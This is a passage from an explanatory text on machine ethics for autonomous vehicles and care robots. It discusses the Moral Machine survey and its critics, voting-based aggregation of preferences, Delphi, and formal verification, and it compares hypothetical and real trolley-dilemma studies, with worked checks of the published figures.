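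Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters. The first contains North America and much of Europe. The second, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, had a weaker preference for sparing the young. The third, which is mainly Latin American and French-speaking, had a stronger preference for sparing women and fit people. A worldwide average therefore describes no region exactly. It also gives some countries much more influence than others, because the number of respondents per country ranged from 101 to 448,125.

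These results do not tell a government what to require of cars. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that the preference for sparing the young clashes with the German ethics commission's rule against distinctions by personal features, and write that policymakers need not follow public opinion on this point. They argue for collecting the data on practical grounds. People will not buy self-driving cars whose principles they reject, and a government that gives children no special protection will have to explain why and should expect a backlash when a car kills a child to save an adult.

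### Adding the option of equal treatment

A more damaging objection is that the survey may not have measured what people want. Bigman and Gray (2020) point out in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that visitors had to favour one group over the other. The researchers asked British and American participants how cars should be programmed, and let only some of them choose to treat both groups equally. Among those without that option, 87.7% chose to save women rather than men, but 97.9% of those who had it chose equal treatment.

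The third option did not mention killing, which might have made it more attractive. In a second study, Bigman and Gray therefore worded it as deciding whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Even so, 92.6% chose it for gender, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status. But 53.1% wanted cars to favour people who were obeying the law, so participants did not always pick the equal option. In a third study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered personal traits.

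A forced choice cannot distinguish a weak preference that only breaks ties from a conviction that gender should count. The survey's design presupposed a gender column in the decision table and measured only its weight. Bigman and Gray illustrate the problem with a hypothetical version in which people must choose between black and white victims. The answers might well show a racial bias, but few people would conclude that the public wants cars to discriminate by race.

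Awad and colleagues replied to Bigman and Gray that their own argument was for making policymakers aware of citizens' preferences. That is a more modest claim than saying policymakers should follow those preferences, but policymakers still need to know which question produced them. Bigman and Gray accept that people may endorse equality in a survey and act differently. For a builder writing a general policy, the question about policy seems more relevant than a series of forced choices, because the car will apply the policy to everyone.

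### From votes to a decision

LaCroix notes that three of the survey's authors also helped to propose using its data to automate decisions. In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues argue that society can approximate ethical principles by aggregating opinions when even ethicists can't agree. Their method has four steps:

1. Voters compare pairs of outcomes.
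2. A program learns a model of each voter's preferences from the features of those outcomes.
3. It combines the individual models into one summary model.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, the summary model predicts how the voters would rank the available outcomes, and a voting rule picks the winner.

The car reaches the last step only if it has no technical way out and the law does not settle the matter.

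In the individual models, a voter's view of each outcome varies randomly around a typical value. The chance that a voter prefers A to B is Φ(value of A − value of B), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This chance is 50% when the values are equal and 84% when A's is higher by 1.

With three or more outcomes, different voting rules can pick different winners from the same votes. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in their system, voting rules will all accept the outcome with the highest typical value in the summary model, provided the rules treat all voters alike, treat all outcomes alike and never penalise an outcome for rising in the rankings. The car therefore only has to calculate this value for each outcome and pick the outcome with the highest.

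The proof applies to votes that the summary model predicts, and these can differ from the votes people would cast. Suppose two voters value A above B by 0.8 and a third values B above A by 2. The first two would each choose A 79% of the time, so A should win a majority vote. But if the builder creates the summary model by averaging the voters' values, B is ahead by about 0.13, and every common voting rule then picks B. A large difference in this model means that a voter answers consistently, so averaging gives more influence to consistent people, which could be defended but departs from the principle of one person, one vote.

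Each voter's model is also based on little evidence. The dataset has 18.25 million comparisons from 1.3 million voters, or about 14 each, fewer than the 20 types of character in the survey. Errors in these models may largely cancel out when the models are averaged, but any one voter's model is unreliable.

Noothigattu and colleagues raise another limit of the fitted values when discussing a similar project on kidney exchange. If people prefer a young patient to an old one with a probability of 0.9, that does not mean the young patient is worth nine times as much. This affects any attempt to combine learned values with risk. Suppose 99.9% of people would save a human rather than a dog. The figure would be the same whether they thought a human was worth ten dogs or ten thousand, so it can't be used to work out how much risk to a human a car should accept to save a dog. A builder who needs that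 answer has to ask people about risks directly.

### Finding missing factors with a neural network

Learning weights does not help if the model lacks the right features. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, use a neural network to find what is missing from a small, readable model. They worked with the 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which both groups were pedestrians.

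Their starting model adds up the values of the characters on each side and includes two rules, one that penalizes making the car swerve and one that penalizes crossing illegally. It converts the difference between the two sides into a probability, as the obstacle model does. This model has 22 weights, while the network has more than 3,000 and no built-in assumptions about how characters combine, so the network can represent patterns that the small model cannot.

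The largest differences between the small model's predictions and a huge dataset are often flukes, so they are an unreliable guide to improving the model. In the dilemma with the largest difference, 99.4% of 649 people apparently chose to kill four humans to save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans.

Agrawal and colleagues explain the problem with a short formula. Let *f* be people's true tendency in a dilemma, *g* the small model's prediction, and *y* the observed data, which equals *f* plus random noise with variance σ². Then:

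average of (y − g)² = average of (f − g)² + σ²

The first term on the right is the error that a better model could remove, and the second is noise that nobody can predict. A network trained on enough data estimates *f* more accurately than the raw answers do. Comparing the small model with the network instead of the data therefore shows the small model's real mistakes more clearly. In practice, the researchers treated the dataset as large enough once the network predicted choices better than the small model did.

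They then listed the dilemmas where the two models disagreed most, looked for what those dilemmas had in common, added it to the small model as a new factor, refitted the model, and repeated these steps.

In many dilemmas on the first list, the car was heading for a human crossing illegally and could swerve into an animal crossing legally. In the largest disagreement, 30% of 2,541 people let the car hit the human. The network predicted 27%, but the small model predicted 70%, because its two penalties together outweighed the difference in value between a human and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans in any choice between humans and animals. They found a similar gap for age and then added all six contrasts that the survey's designers had built in.

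| Model | What it contains | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing | 63.0% |
| Values only | One value per character | 71.9% |
| Starting model | Both | 75.6% |
| Round 1 | Six contrasts, such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| Round 2 | More contrasts, such as pregnant women against others | 76.4% |
| Round 3 | Two-way combinations of contrasts, lane and crossing signal | 76.4% |
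| Round 4 | Three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | No fixed form | 76.8% |

A lookup table of the majority's answer to each dilemma reaches 80.4%, partly because it is tested on the same answers it was built from.

The gain of 1.2 percentage points amounts to about 180,000 decisions across the dataset. An average also hides large errors on particular kinds of dilemma, like the one where the small model predicted 70% instead of 30%. An automatic search that started with more than 1,500 features and discarded the unhelpful ones never got above 75.9%. A search through combinations of two or three features could not find the contrasts, which depend on every character on both sides at once, so people had to recognise and name them.

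The network can detect a missing feature from a pattern of errors, even if no two descriptions match, whereas GenEth detects one only when two verdicts contradict each other. With either method, a person has to supply the feature.

Agrawal and colleagues call the final model entirely interpretable, but it has more than 200 weights, and each means little on its own. A dog's value, 0.333, is higher than an old man's, 0.271, and the model favours the old man only because of separate terms, including one of 1.034 for humans against animals. A builder can trace any verdict through the terms, which is impossible with the network, but nobody could judge the model by reading the list of weights.

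### Factors that predict well but may be wrong

A builder should hesitate to use some of the factors the method uncovered. The rule favouring humans over animals worked badly when the human was a criminal, so the researchers excluded criminals from it and gave them a separate term. When there was no crossing signal and the car was heading for a man or an overweight person, participants treated that person almost as though they were crossing illegally, but they gave women and athletes the benefit of the doubt.

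The team tested three such effects with about 2,000 new participants in preregistered experiments, in which researchers publish their predictions before collecting data. The first two effects reappeared. The third was that people excuse children for crossing illegally unless an adult is with them. The paper reports support for it, but its table of results shows participants saving unaccompanied children less often than accompanied ones, for example 64% against 71%. Either the table's columns are swapped or the effect was the opposite of the prediction.

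The result on criminals also depended on who was answering. When there was no signal and the car had to hit either a criminal straight ahead or a dog by swerving, 44% of Moral Machine visitors saved the criminal, compared with 68% of participants in the new experiment. Both groups saved criminals less often than they saved other humans, so both sets of answers support the psychological finding. But a car that followed the majority would kill the criminal if it used the Moral Machine answers and the dog if it used the new ones.

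A builder therefore needs to check both whether each proposed factor improves predictions and whether it is a good reason for treating people differently. The criminal factor passes the first test but fails the second on almost any moral theory. The law on weighting people by personal characteristics would exclude several other factors.

### Everyday situations in free text

All these models describe a situation with a fixed list of features. Delphi, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021; journal version 2025), instead accepts a description in ordinary language and returns a judgement such as "it's bad" or "you shouldn't". Its creators trained a language model on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which they compiled from existing datasets of social norms, moral judgements, short moral stories and biased statements. Paid online workers supplied the labels in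 those datasets.

Delphi covers far more situations than a model with hand-picked features. Somebody can ask it about driving past a child at the kerb, reading a friend's messages or leaving a party early, without first deciding which features matter. It can also respond to details that no one thought to encode. But when it makes a mistake, there is no clause or weight that a builder could point to as the cause, and nothing in the model separates facts from moral judgements. The builder could add more examples to correct the mistake, but could not be sure which other judgements would change.

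The training data also mix different kinds of judgement. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to Jiang and colleagues, gives two examples from Delphi's output: drinking soy milk is "bad" if you are allergic to soy, which is medical advice, and Mormons should not drink coffee, which is a religious rule. A car that treated every such answer as a moral verdict would not distinguish a passenger's unwise choice from an injury to somebody else.

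The same response questions whether the Norm Bank is a fair sample of the situations that call for moral judgement. Delphi learns how likely each judgement is for a given situation, so it needs training examples that resemble the situations it will face. Nobody has a list of all morally significant situations to sample from, and adding more examples from the same sources doesn't ensure that the sample is fair.

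### Language models that only extract features

A builder can keep both some of the coverage and an explicit principle by using a hybrid, in which a language model extracts the features from a description and a separate rule or formula gives the verdict. Given a report that the driver is looking at her phone and a man is crossing ahead, the language model might record a threat of harm and no deliberate choice by the driver. A principle like GenEth's would then determine whether the car should take control, and the system could still cite the clause and judged case behind the decision.

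This moves the problem of encoding from the ethicists to the language model. In the pedestrian case, the four-case principle gave four different results depending on whether harm and collision scored 0, 1 or 2. So if a language model scored the same event differently after a change of wording, the verdict could change even though the principle stayed the same. Small errors also accumulate. If the model gets each of six features right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, it gets all six right only 74% of the time.

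The builder can test the extraction separately by rewording each scenario to check that the features stay the same, and by comparing the features with people's scores. The language model should also fill in the features without seeing the verdicts on the options. Otherwise, it may produce scores that support the answer it would have given anyway, and the explicit principle would only make that answer look reasoned.

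Agrawal and colleagues' cycle could also work here, with a model like Delphi in place of the neural network. The builder would look for everyday situations where the model's judgements differ from those of the explicit principle. Some of these would reveal features missing from the principle. Others would only reflect a misread sentence or a custom that Delphi had learned instead of a moral rule, so people would have to judge the cases before the builder added anything to the principle.

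### Agreement and correctness

A model that predicts people's judgements well may still be wrong, because the people may be wrong. Noothigattu and colleagues quote an argument that the mistakes of individuals "are washed out in the aggregate". This is true of independent mistakes. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of judging a case correctly, and they err independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. But if a shared prejudice lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be wrong about 98% of the time, and collecting more judgements will only make the wrong answer look more certain.

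Aggregation also doesn't turn preferences into a moral theory. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) discusses the suggestion that combining voters' preferences maximises utility and so yields ethical decisions in the utilitarian sense, but points out that people may base their preferences on something other than utility in that sense. For example, a voter who spares an executive rather than a homeless man may do so out of admiration for executives, and adding up a million such votes would measure how common that admiration is rather than how much good the choice does for the people on the road.

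Learning from behaviour carries a similar risk. *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* proposes a machine that learns to classify actions as right, wrong or neutral from data on how humans typically behave. On a road where most drivers exceed the speed limit, such a machine could learn to classify speeding as right.

Agreement counts for more when it persists across changes that should make no moral difference, such as who answers, how long they have and how the question is asked. The preference for humans over animals appeared among both drivers in virtual reality and millions of website visitors, and the German ethics commission adopted it after deliberation. The preference for women mostly disappeared once people could choose equal treatment. But new participants also saved criminals less often, so a bias can persist across such changes too. A builder could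 reasonably include the preference for humans over animals and leave out the preference for women and the bias against criminals, even though the model would then predict the Moral Machine data slightly less well.

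## Checking a model against its rules and against experts

A model's principle needs a check separate from the data used to build it, whether it comes from millions of survey answers or from a few ethicists. Builders often leave this check out. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) reviewed 49 papers describing 48 machines with some explicit ethics. They report that over half of the authors gave no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few example scenarios or a remark that the results looked reasonable. Of the rest, about half ran tests and half gave a formal proof.

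The survey's own table is slightly more favorable than this summary. Of its 50 entries, 25 have no evaluation or an informal one, 15 have a test, nine have a proof, and one has both. Only six of the 16 tests compared the machine with experts.

There is little sign that this has changed, though no later survey seems to have repeated the count. Dyoub and Lisi (2025) also write in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* that most work in the field has no evaluation or only an informal one, but they cite the 2020 survey for this. More recently, Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan write in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* that the field lacks agreed standards for evaluating and comparing such systems.

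### Going through every pair

If a model is small enough, a builder can check every comparison it could make. Suppose each option may harm a person, cross a solid line, or make the passenger late, in any combination. This gives 2³ = 8 possible combinations of faults and 28 pairs to compare. In 19 of these pairs, one option has all the other's faults and at least one more, so the other is better under any sensible principle. The remaining nine pairs are trade-offs.

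The rulebook from the fallen-branch example treats harm as worse than crossing the line or a delay, but does not rank those two against each other. It settles 26 of the 28 pairs of options. In each of the other two pairs, one option crosses the line and the other causes a delay, with neither option harming anyone in one pair and both causing harm in the other. Once the builder has found these two pairs, someone can judge them in a minute.

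Ten features give 1,024 profiles and 523,776 pairs. A computer can still check them quickly, but the share of trade-offs rises from about a third to 89%, or 465,751 pairs. An ethicist who judged one trade-off a minute for 40 hours a week would need almost four years to judge them all. With 30 features, checking every pair is impractical even for a computer, because there are about 5.8 × 10¹⁷ pairs, which would take about 18 years at a billion pairs a second.

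Some larger models can still be checked because their principle uses only part of the information. For example, GenEth's driving principle depends only on the differences between two actions. The ranges in its six judged cases give 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 possible combinations of differences. Applying the published clauses to all of them shows that the principle can always compare two actions, but the result is a tie for 12,995 of the combinations, or 71%. These ties include the tie between leaving the lane and hitting a person, and one between preventing slight damage to a vehicle and preventing serious harm to a person.

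Some of these combinations could never occur on a road, but a regression suite of the six judged cases would not cover the ones that could.

### Proving that a machine follows its policy

Listing profiles covers only single comparisons, but a machine also receives information, forms beliefs and acts in sequence. A *model checker*, like the program that rechecked the smart home's contexts, explores every state another program can reach and tests whether a stated requirement holds in each.

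The ETHAN system decides what an unmanned aircraft should do in exceptional circumstances. A separate planner proposes several plans and labels each with the ethical principles it would break, for example by causing a collision or violating the rules of the air. ETHAN chooses among the plans using an *ethical policy*. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis et al., 2017) describes this policy as a complete ranking of abstract principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property". According to Dennis and Fisher, model checking established that if ETHAN picks a plan that breaks a principle, every other available plan is worse.

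A proof by model checking covers far more cases than a set of examples could. Suppose there are three plans and four principles. Each plan can break any combination of the four principles, so it has 16 possible labels, and the three plans together have 16³ = 4,096 combinations of labels. The proof holds for all of them, including those that no tester would have thought of. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and five plans and ten principles would give 2⁵⁰, or about a million billion. Model checkers can handle larger models by treating many similar states together, but the number of combinations can still grow too large to check.

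The proof also does not check the labels or the ranking. "Worse" means worse according to the policy, so if the policy ranked property above people, the aircraft would obey it and the proof would still hold. ETHAN depends on other parts of the system to propose plans and identify which principles each one breaks. A car built this way could label a pedestrian as an object, as the software in the Tempe crash sometimes did, and then hit her while satisfying every property the model checker had proved.

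A proof can also cover a machine slightly different from the original. The Bristol laboratory's first robot scored each action with a weighted sum of distances to danger and to its goal. To verify the robot, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield converted this score into logical comparisons of how severe each outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. Their result applies to the original robot only if both versions choose the same actions, which somebody has to test separately.

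### Checking the rules and their content together

Dyoub and Lisi try to combine verification and validation in one method. Their example is a care robot whose patient refuses medication, a variant of the dilemma in MedEthEx. The robot can accept the refusal, try again later or try again at once. Its rules use *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement such as "the condition is severe" can be true to any degree between 0 and 1. The rules derive a level of risk from the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition, and then an action from the level of risk. Each rule also has a certainty between 0 and 1.

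Dyoub and Lisi turn the rules into a *Petri net*, a diagram in which circles stand for statements and bars for the rules that connect them. By tracing which statements can lead to which others, they look for four structural faults:

- a condition that nothing can make true, or a conclusion that leads nowhere
- rules that lead to contradictory conclusions
- rules that depend on each other in a circle
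- rules that repeat or include one another.

The medication model has none of these faults, but Dyoub and Lisi find a gap when they compare it with a reference model written with medical experts. The experts also considered the long-term consequences of missing the medication. If those are moderate or serious, the experts want the robot to try again later even when the immediate risk is low. The structural check could not have revealed this omission because none of the robot's rules mentioned long-term consequences.

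After adding the missing factor and rule, Dyoub and Lisi ran two of the experts' test cases. In the first, "the condition is severe" is true to degree 0.9 and "the mental condition is bad" to degree 0.8, and the experts expect "the risk is high" to exceed 0.7. The method multiplies the lower of the two degrees by the rule's certainty of 0.9, giving 0.72, so the model passes. In the second, the experts expect "try again later" to exceed 0.7, but the model reaches only 0.64. Dyoub and Lisi conclude that the model still contains errors.

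The second result depends on two rules, each with a certainty of 0.8, but the printed calculation multiplies by only one of them. Multiplying by both gives 0.51. Even if every fact about the patient were completely true, two such rules in a row could give no more than 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so no patient could pass this test. The experts' reference model uses the same two certainties and therefore fails as well. Because the experts' rules contradict their expected result, the builder has to go back to the experts instead of adjusting the robot.

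This finding is useful because it shows that a reference model needs checking too. But the example is small, and Dyoub and Lisi have so far programmed only the part that calculates risk.

### Where the right answers come from

Testing a machine's moral judgment requires right answers to compare its answers with. Tolmeijer and colleagues discuss three sources for these, each with problems. The public disagrees across cultures, and large majorities once accepted slavery. Ethicists know the arguments but remain divided on basic questions. The law doesn't cover most everyday conduct. For example, ordinary lies are legal in most contexts, but people would be outraged by a machine that lied constantly. Tolmeijer and colleagues add that these problems matter less in practice than in theory, because in many domains hard dilemmas are rare and experts and the public agree on how to behave.

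Anderson and Anderson compared GenEth's answers with those of ethicists. In their "Ethical Turing Test", a machine and an ethicist face the same dilemmas and choose the preferable action in each. The machine passes if a "significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's, though Anderson and Anderson set no pass mark. Five ethicists, one of whom worked on the project, each answered 28 multiple-choice questions. The questions covered the four domains in which GenEth had learned a principle: reminding patients about medication, deciding whether to challenge a patient's refusal of treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. The ethicists agreed with GenEth on 123 of 140 answers, or about 88%.

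Several details weaken this result. About 60% of the questions were cases that GenEth had learned from. The driving questions included all six training cases and only two new ones: a driver slightly over the speed limit, and a hay bale with no vehicle close behind. The project's own ethicist agreed with GenEth every time. The other four disagreed three, three, four and seven times, so they agreed 95 times out of 112, or 85%.

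Anderson and Anderson stress that a majority agreed with the system on every question, and they take this as a sign of consensus. The 17 disagreements fell on 11 questions, with at most two dissenters on each, so six questions must have had two dissenters and five must have had one. Because the project's ethicist never dissented, the four outside ethicists were evenly split on those six questions, and the majority for GenEth on more than a fifth of the test depended on the vote of someone who had helped to build it.

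Treatment refusal was the most disputed domain. Anderson and Anderson find this reassuring because a machine is less likely to work alone there than in the other three domains. They also expect agreement to rise if the questions make the relevant features clearer. It probably would, but the test would then reveal less about situations where nobody has pointed out those features.

The test also does not require experts to give their reasons. An ethicist may agree that the car should take over from a weaving driver but reject the clause that lets any gain in lane-keeping justify taking over.

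### Two ethicists and a robot that bends rules

A yes-or-no comparison suits a machine with a fixed principle better than one whose owners can adjust its priorities, because more than one response may then be acceptable. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) therefore had ethicists rate behaviour on a scale.

In their simulation, a robot reminds an elderly resident to take medication. The resident postpones the reminder, then acknowledges it, but does not take the medicine. The robot can alert a care worker, record the missed dose or remind the resident again. Its two rules are to obey the resident and to report a dose the resident has acknowledged but not taken. It may break a rule if a database of similar cases, judged by an experienced care worker, supports doing so and the action fits the robot's "character". This character is a set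 of values for the weight the robot gives to autonomy and wellbeing and the amount of risk it will accept.

Ramanayake and Nallur gave the robot four characters and ran each in six cases. The medicine was a painkiller, a blood pressure drug or insulin, and the resident had previously missed no doses or two. Two ethicists rated all 24 behaviours from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 5 (highly acceptable).

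The average rating was 4.1, and the only rating below 3 went to a robot that kept asking the resident to take a painkiller. The ethicists gave identical ratings to 12 of the behaviours, differed by 1 point on 10, and differed by 2 points on the other 2. The average was 3.7 in the three cases where some robots bent a rule and 4.5 in the other three, where every robot simply alerted the care worker.

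These lower ratings do not show that bending the rules was a mistake, because the cases differ and the ethicists never rated a robot that always followed its rules. The ratings also partly measure whether a robot acted in line with its settings, as well as whether its behaviour was acceptable. When the resident had missed two doses of the blood pressure drug, all four robots did the same thing, but one ethicist rated them 3, 3, 4 and 5. The ethicist explained the low scores by saying that the two robots with the strongest focus on autonomy should have acted more in character, even against the expert's advice. It would be better to ask the ethicists separately whether the behaviour was acceptable and whether it fitted the robot's character, and to hide the care worker's opinion, which both ethicists knew, until they had answered.

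### The Moral Turing Test

The Andersons took the idea for their test from Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, who discussed a Moral Turing Test in 2000. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In the moral version, the conversation is about right and wrong, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably identify it. People can use this test without first agreeing on a moral theory.

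It also sets an odd standard, because a machine could fail by giving noticeably better answers than a person. Allen and his co-authors therefore considered a comparative version, in which the judge decides whether the machine or the person is less moral.

In *Against the moral Turing test* (2016), Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz of Tufts University reject moral tests based on imitation. They argue that such tests reward deception, let poor reasoning pass and may accept worse conduct than the machine is capable of. They prefer verification, by which they mean designing transparent reasoning that lets people reliably predict how the system will act.

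One can reply that verification needs a specification, and somebody still has to judge whether that specification is morally acceptable. The smart home that refused to evacuate its occupants followed its specification correctly. The comparative version avoids part of the objection, since a machine can do well without passing as human. The Andersons' test compares the machine's choices with those of ethicists, and GenEth's clauses can be inspected. But none of these replies answers the point about reasoning, because a judge who sees only answers cannot tell whether the machine would act on the reasons it gives.

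Language models have made this more pressing. PsyPost's *AI-generated moral advice seen as superior to human answers, study finds* describes a survey in which 286 American adults compared ten pairs of written explanations of why an action was right or wrong, with one in each pair written by a person and the other by GPT-4. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Outperforms Humans in Moral Judgments*, participants who did not know the source rated the AI's answers as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. These ratings are evidence of how convincing the explanations were, but not of what a car running the same model would do on the road. A well-written justification might even make a bad verdict harder to notice.

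### Dilemmas as benchmarks

Builders could share a collection of test dilemmas instead of assembling a new panel for each system. Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues (2018) distinguish three kinds of dilemma in *Cake, death, and trolleys* and think only two make good benchmarks.

They set aside classic moral dilemmas, such as the trolley problem, because these are meant to expose weaknesses in theories and have no agreed answer. LaCroix also rejects them as benchmarks.

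The second kind is easy for people but not for machines. In "Cake or Death", a machine is uncertain whether baking people a cake or killing them is ethical. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) gives a numerical version. Baking earns 1 if baking is ethical, killing three people earns 3 if killing is ethical, and a wrong action earns 0. The machine may ask a companion before it acts. If *p* is the probability it assigns to killing being ethical, the expected reward is 1 − *p* for baking at once, 3*p* for killing at once, and 1 + 2*p* for asking first. Asking is never worse than the other two. But if the machine cannot ask, it kills whenever *p* is above a quarter, even when it assigns baking almost three times the probability of being right.

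This tests whether a machine that learns its values handles its own uncertainty safely. It is much less informative about an explicit model, because the builder can make the model pass by writing one rule against killing. Nallur also warns that a machine able to change its own values could avoid the hard choices the test is meant to pose.

The third kind arises only because a machine is in control. Suppose a lorry takes over from its driver whenever people are ahead, so that terrorists can't use it as a weapon. Robbers can then stop it by standing in the road. GenEth's feature for harm to persons covers both the driver and the people ahead, but someone has to establish which of them is in danger before scoring the two actions. Bjørgen and colleagues suggest using such cases to find out which values a machine follows when its maker keeps the workings secret. A single verdict will rarely reveal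 those values, because many principles can produce the same verdict, but a series of variants could narrow down the principles.

Bjørgen and colleagues, most of them master's students in Bergen, also built a prototype of an open online collection of dilemmas. They say in its catalogue entry, *DilemmaZ* (Bjørgen, Madsen and colleagues, 2017), that it contains only the dilemmas they managed to find. It can hold formal versions as well as plain-language descriptions. The formal versions are valuable for explicit models, because two builders who encode the same dilemma differently may be testing different things.

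A newer benchmark, *MoralityGym* (2026), uses "morality chains", which rank the norms that apply to a dilemma. In its example chain for pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley, avoiding personal force ranks above saving many people. A chain makes the expected answer explicit, so testers can see what they are measuring. But the score only measures how well a machine follows that ranking, and people who would push the man to save the others will not accept it as a measure of morality.

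### Which check finds which fault

The methods differ most clearly in which mistakes they can catch. The table lists some faults from earlier models and the check most likely to reveal each one.

| Fault | Check | What the check depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Axioms about victims contradict each other | Theorem prover or structural check | Only the axioms, plus a scenario that triggers the contradiction |
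| Rulebook does not rank delay against the line | Going through every pair | A small number of features |
| Smart home will not evacuate in a fire | Model checking | Somebody having written down that it must evacuate |
| Medication model ignores long-term consequences | Comparison with an expert reference model | Experts who think of the factor themselves |
| Ethicists who supplied the cases share a prejudice | A panel from outside the project | Members who do not share the prejudice |
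| Car labels a pedestrian as an object | None of these | A test that starts from what the sensors record |

The first two checks need almost no human judgement, so a builder should run them before consulting experts, who can then concentrate on the remaining trade-offs. No method catches the last fault, because each begins with a finished description of the situation.

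## Testing a model on realistic cases

The checks described so far mostly use short cases written for the purpose, and builders often treat success on them as a sign that a machine will do well elsewhere. Nallur finds that many builders use dilemmas as a substitute for validation, counting a machine's ethics as successfully implemented if it resolves the dilemma in a particular way. He also notes that MedEthEx, which learned its principle from four medical cases, was a proof of concept that its makers never tested with human users in a real setting.

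The comparison between simple cases and real ones has been studied most in people. Researchers can ask someone about a dilemma on paper, put the same person in a real one a week later, and see whether their choice matches their earlier answer.

### Hypothetical and real dilemmas

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a trolley problem with live mice. Students at Ghent University first read ten hypothetical dilemmas and rated, from 1 to 5, how appropriate it would be to sacrifice one victim to save several. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came individually to a laboratory where two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse, were wired to an electroshock machine. When a 20-second timer ran out, the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No mouse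 actually got a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the set-up and said what they would do.

In the laboratory, 16% of students let the five mice take the shock, while 34% of those who only read about the choice said they would. A model fitted to the written answers would have predicted about twice as many refusals to intervene as occurred in the laboratory.

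The ratings of the ten dilemmas also seemed to lose their predictive power in the laboratory. Each extra point of willingness to sacrifice one victim multiplied the odds of choosing to press the button by 2.14 among the readers and by 1.35 in the laboratory, where the effect was not statistically significant. People with higher ratings did feel less doubt and discomfort, and they pressed the button more quickly. Bostyn and colleagues conclude that hypothetical dilemmas help explain how people think about moral choices but have little value for predicting what they do.

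The numbers don't support such a strong conclusion. The published test statistics imply a 95% range of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the laboratory figure, which includes 2.14, so the ratings might have predicted real choices just as well as imagined ones. Replying to critics in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) put the study's power, meaning its chance of detecting an association as strong as the readers', at at least 97%. With a range that wide, a little over 50% seems more realistic. Perhaps their calculation treated one point on the rating scale as one standard deviation, when the actual standard deviation was 0.70.

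The laboratory choice was also not fully real to the students. When asked afterwards, they said they had been 55% sure, on average, that the mice would not be shocked. Most still felt very uncomfortable, and taking their scepticism into account did not change the results.

A follow-up study used human volunteers and real shocks. The record of its preprint, *Beyond Hypotheticals* (2024), lists 438 participants. In *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, Bostyn describes three volunteers sitting with electrodes on their wrists, two of whom were about to get a safe but painful shock. The participant could do nothing, or walk up to the third volunteer, look them in the eyes and press a button on their shoulder so that they got the shock instead. This time, earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas did predict behaviour. The abstract of *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* calls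 the prediction moderate, while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

After watching the shocks, participants faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. According to Bostyn, the first decision did not help predict the second. That can be true even though two-thirds repeated their choice, because if 79% of people pick the more popular option each time and the two choices are unrelated, about a third will switch by chance.

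Participants gave reasons that the usual written dilemma leaves out. One thought the two volunteers at least had each other, while the single person was already unlucky to be sitting alone. Another deliberately reversed their earlier choice, and a third did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. A decision table with one column for the number of people hurt does not capture these reasons. To represent the second round, a builder would need a feature for who has already suffered. A similar problem arises in traffic, where a car that passes cyclists a little too closely on every trip puts the risk on the same people each time, although no single pass looks serious.

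In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the tracks with money. He recruited 301 people who had answered life-and-death trolley questions four to five years earlier and had them decide whether a trolley would destroy other participants' one-dollar bonuses on the main track or the side track. They faced 15 combinations, such as five bonuses against one, and a scenario picked at random determined which bonuses were actually lost. The old answers were still statistically significant predictors of the new choices. However, both tasks used trolleys, tracks and a lever, so the result shows that people are consistent across two similar puzzles. Losing a dollar is also a mild harm. Dark personality traits had predicted the hypothetical choices but did not have the same link with choices about real money.

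| Study | Real choice | Participants | Did hypothetical answers predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostyn and colleagues | Shock to five mice or one | 192 | Not significantly, with a wide margin of error |
| *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* | Shock to two people or one | 438 | Modestly |
| Dickinson | Loss of other people's bonuses | 301 | Yes, in a very similar task |

The studies suggest that hypothetical answers give some information about real choices, and probably more when the two situations are similar. They do not settle whether a builder should copy the hypothetical answers or the real choices. Bialek (2019) defends hypothetical judgements against the view that we can learn little from them. This defence is somewhat persuasive for a machine, because a car should do what people would endorse on reflection, which may differ from what they do with 20 seconds on a timer. But several of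 the follow-up's participants did not simply panic; they changed their minds because of facts that a written dilemma would have omitted. A model's test cases should include those facts.

### Commonsense driving tests

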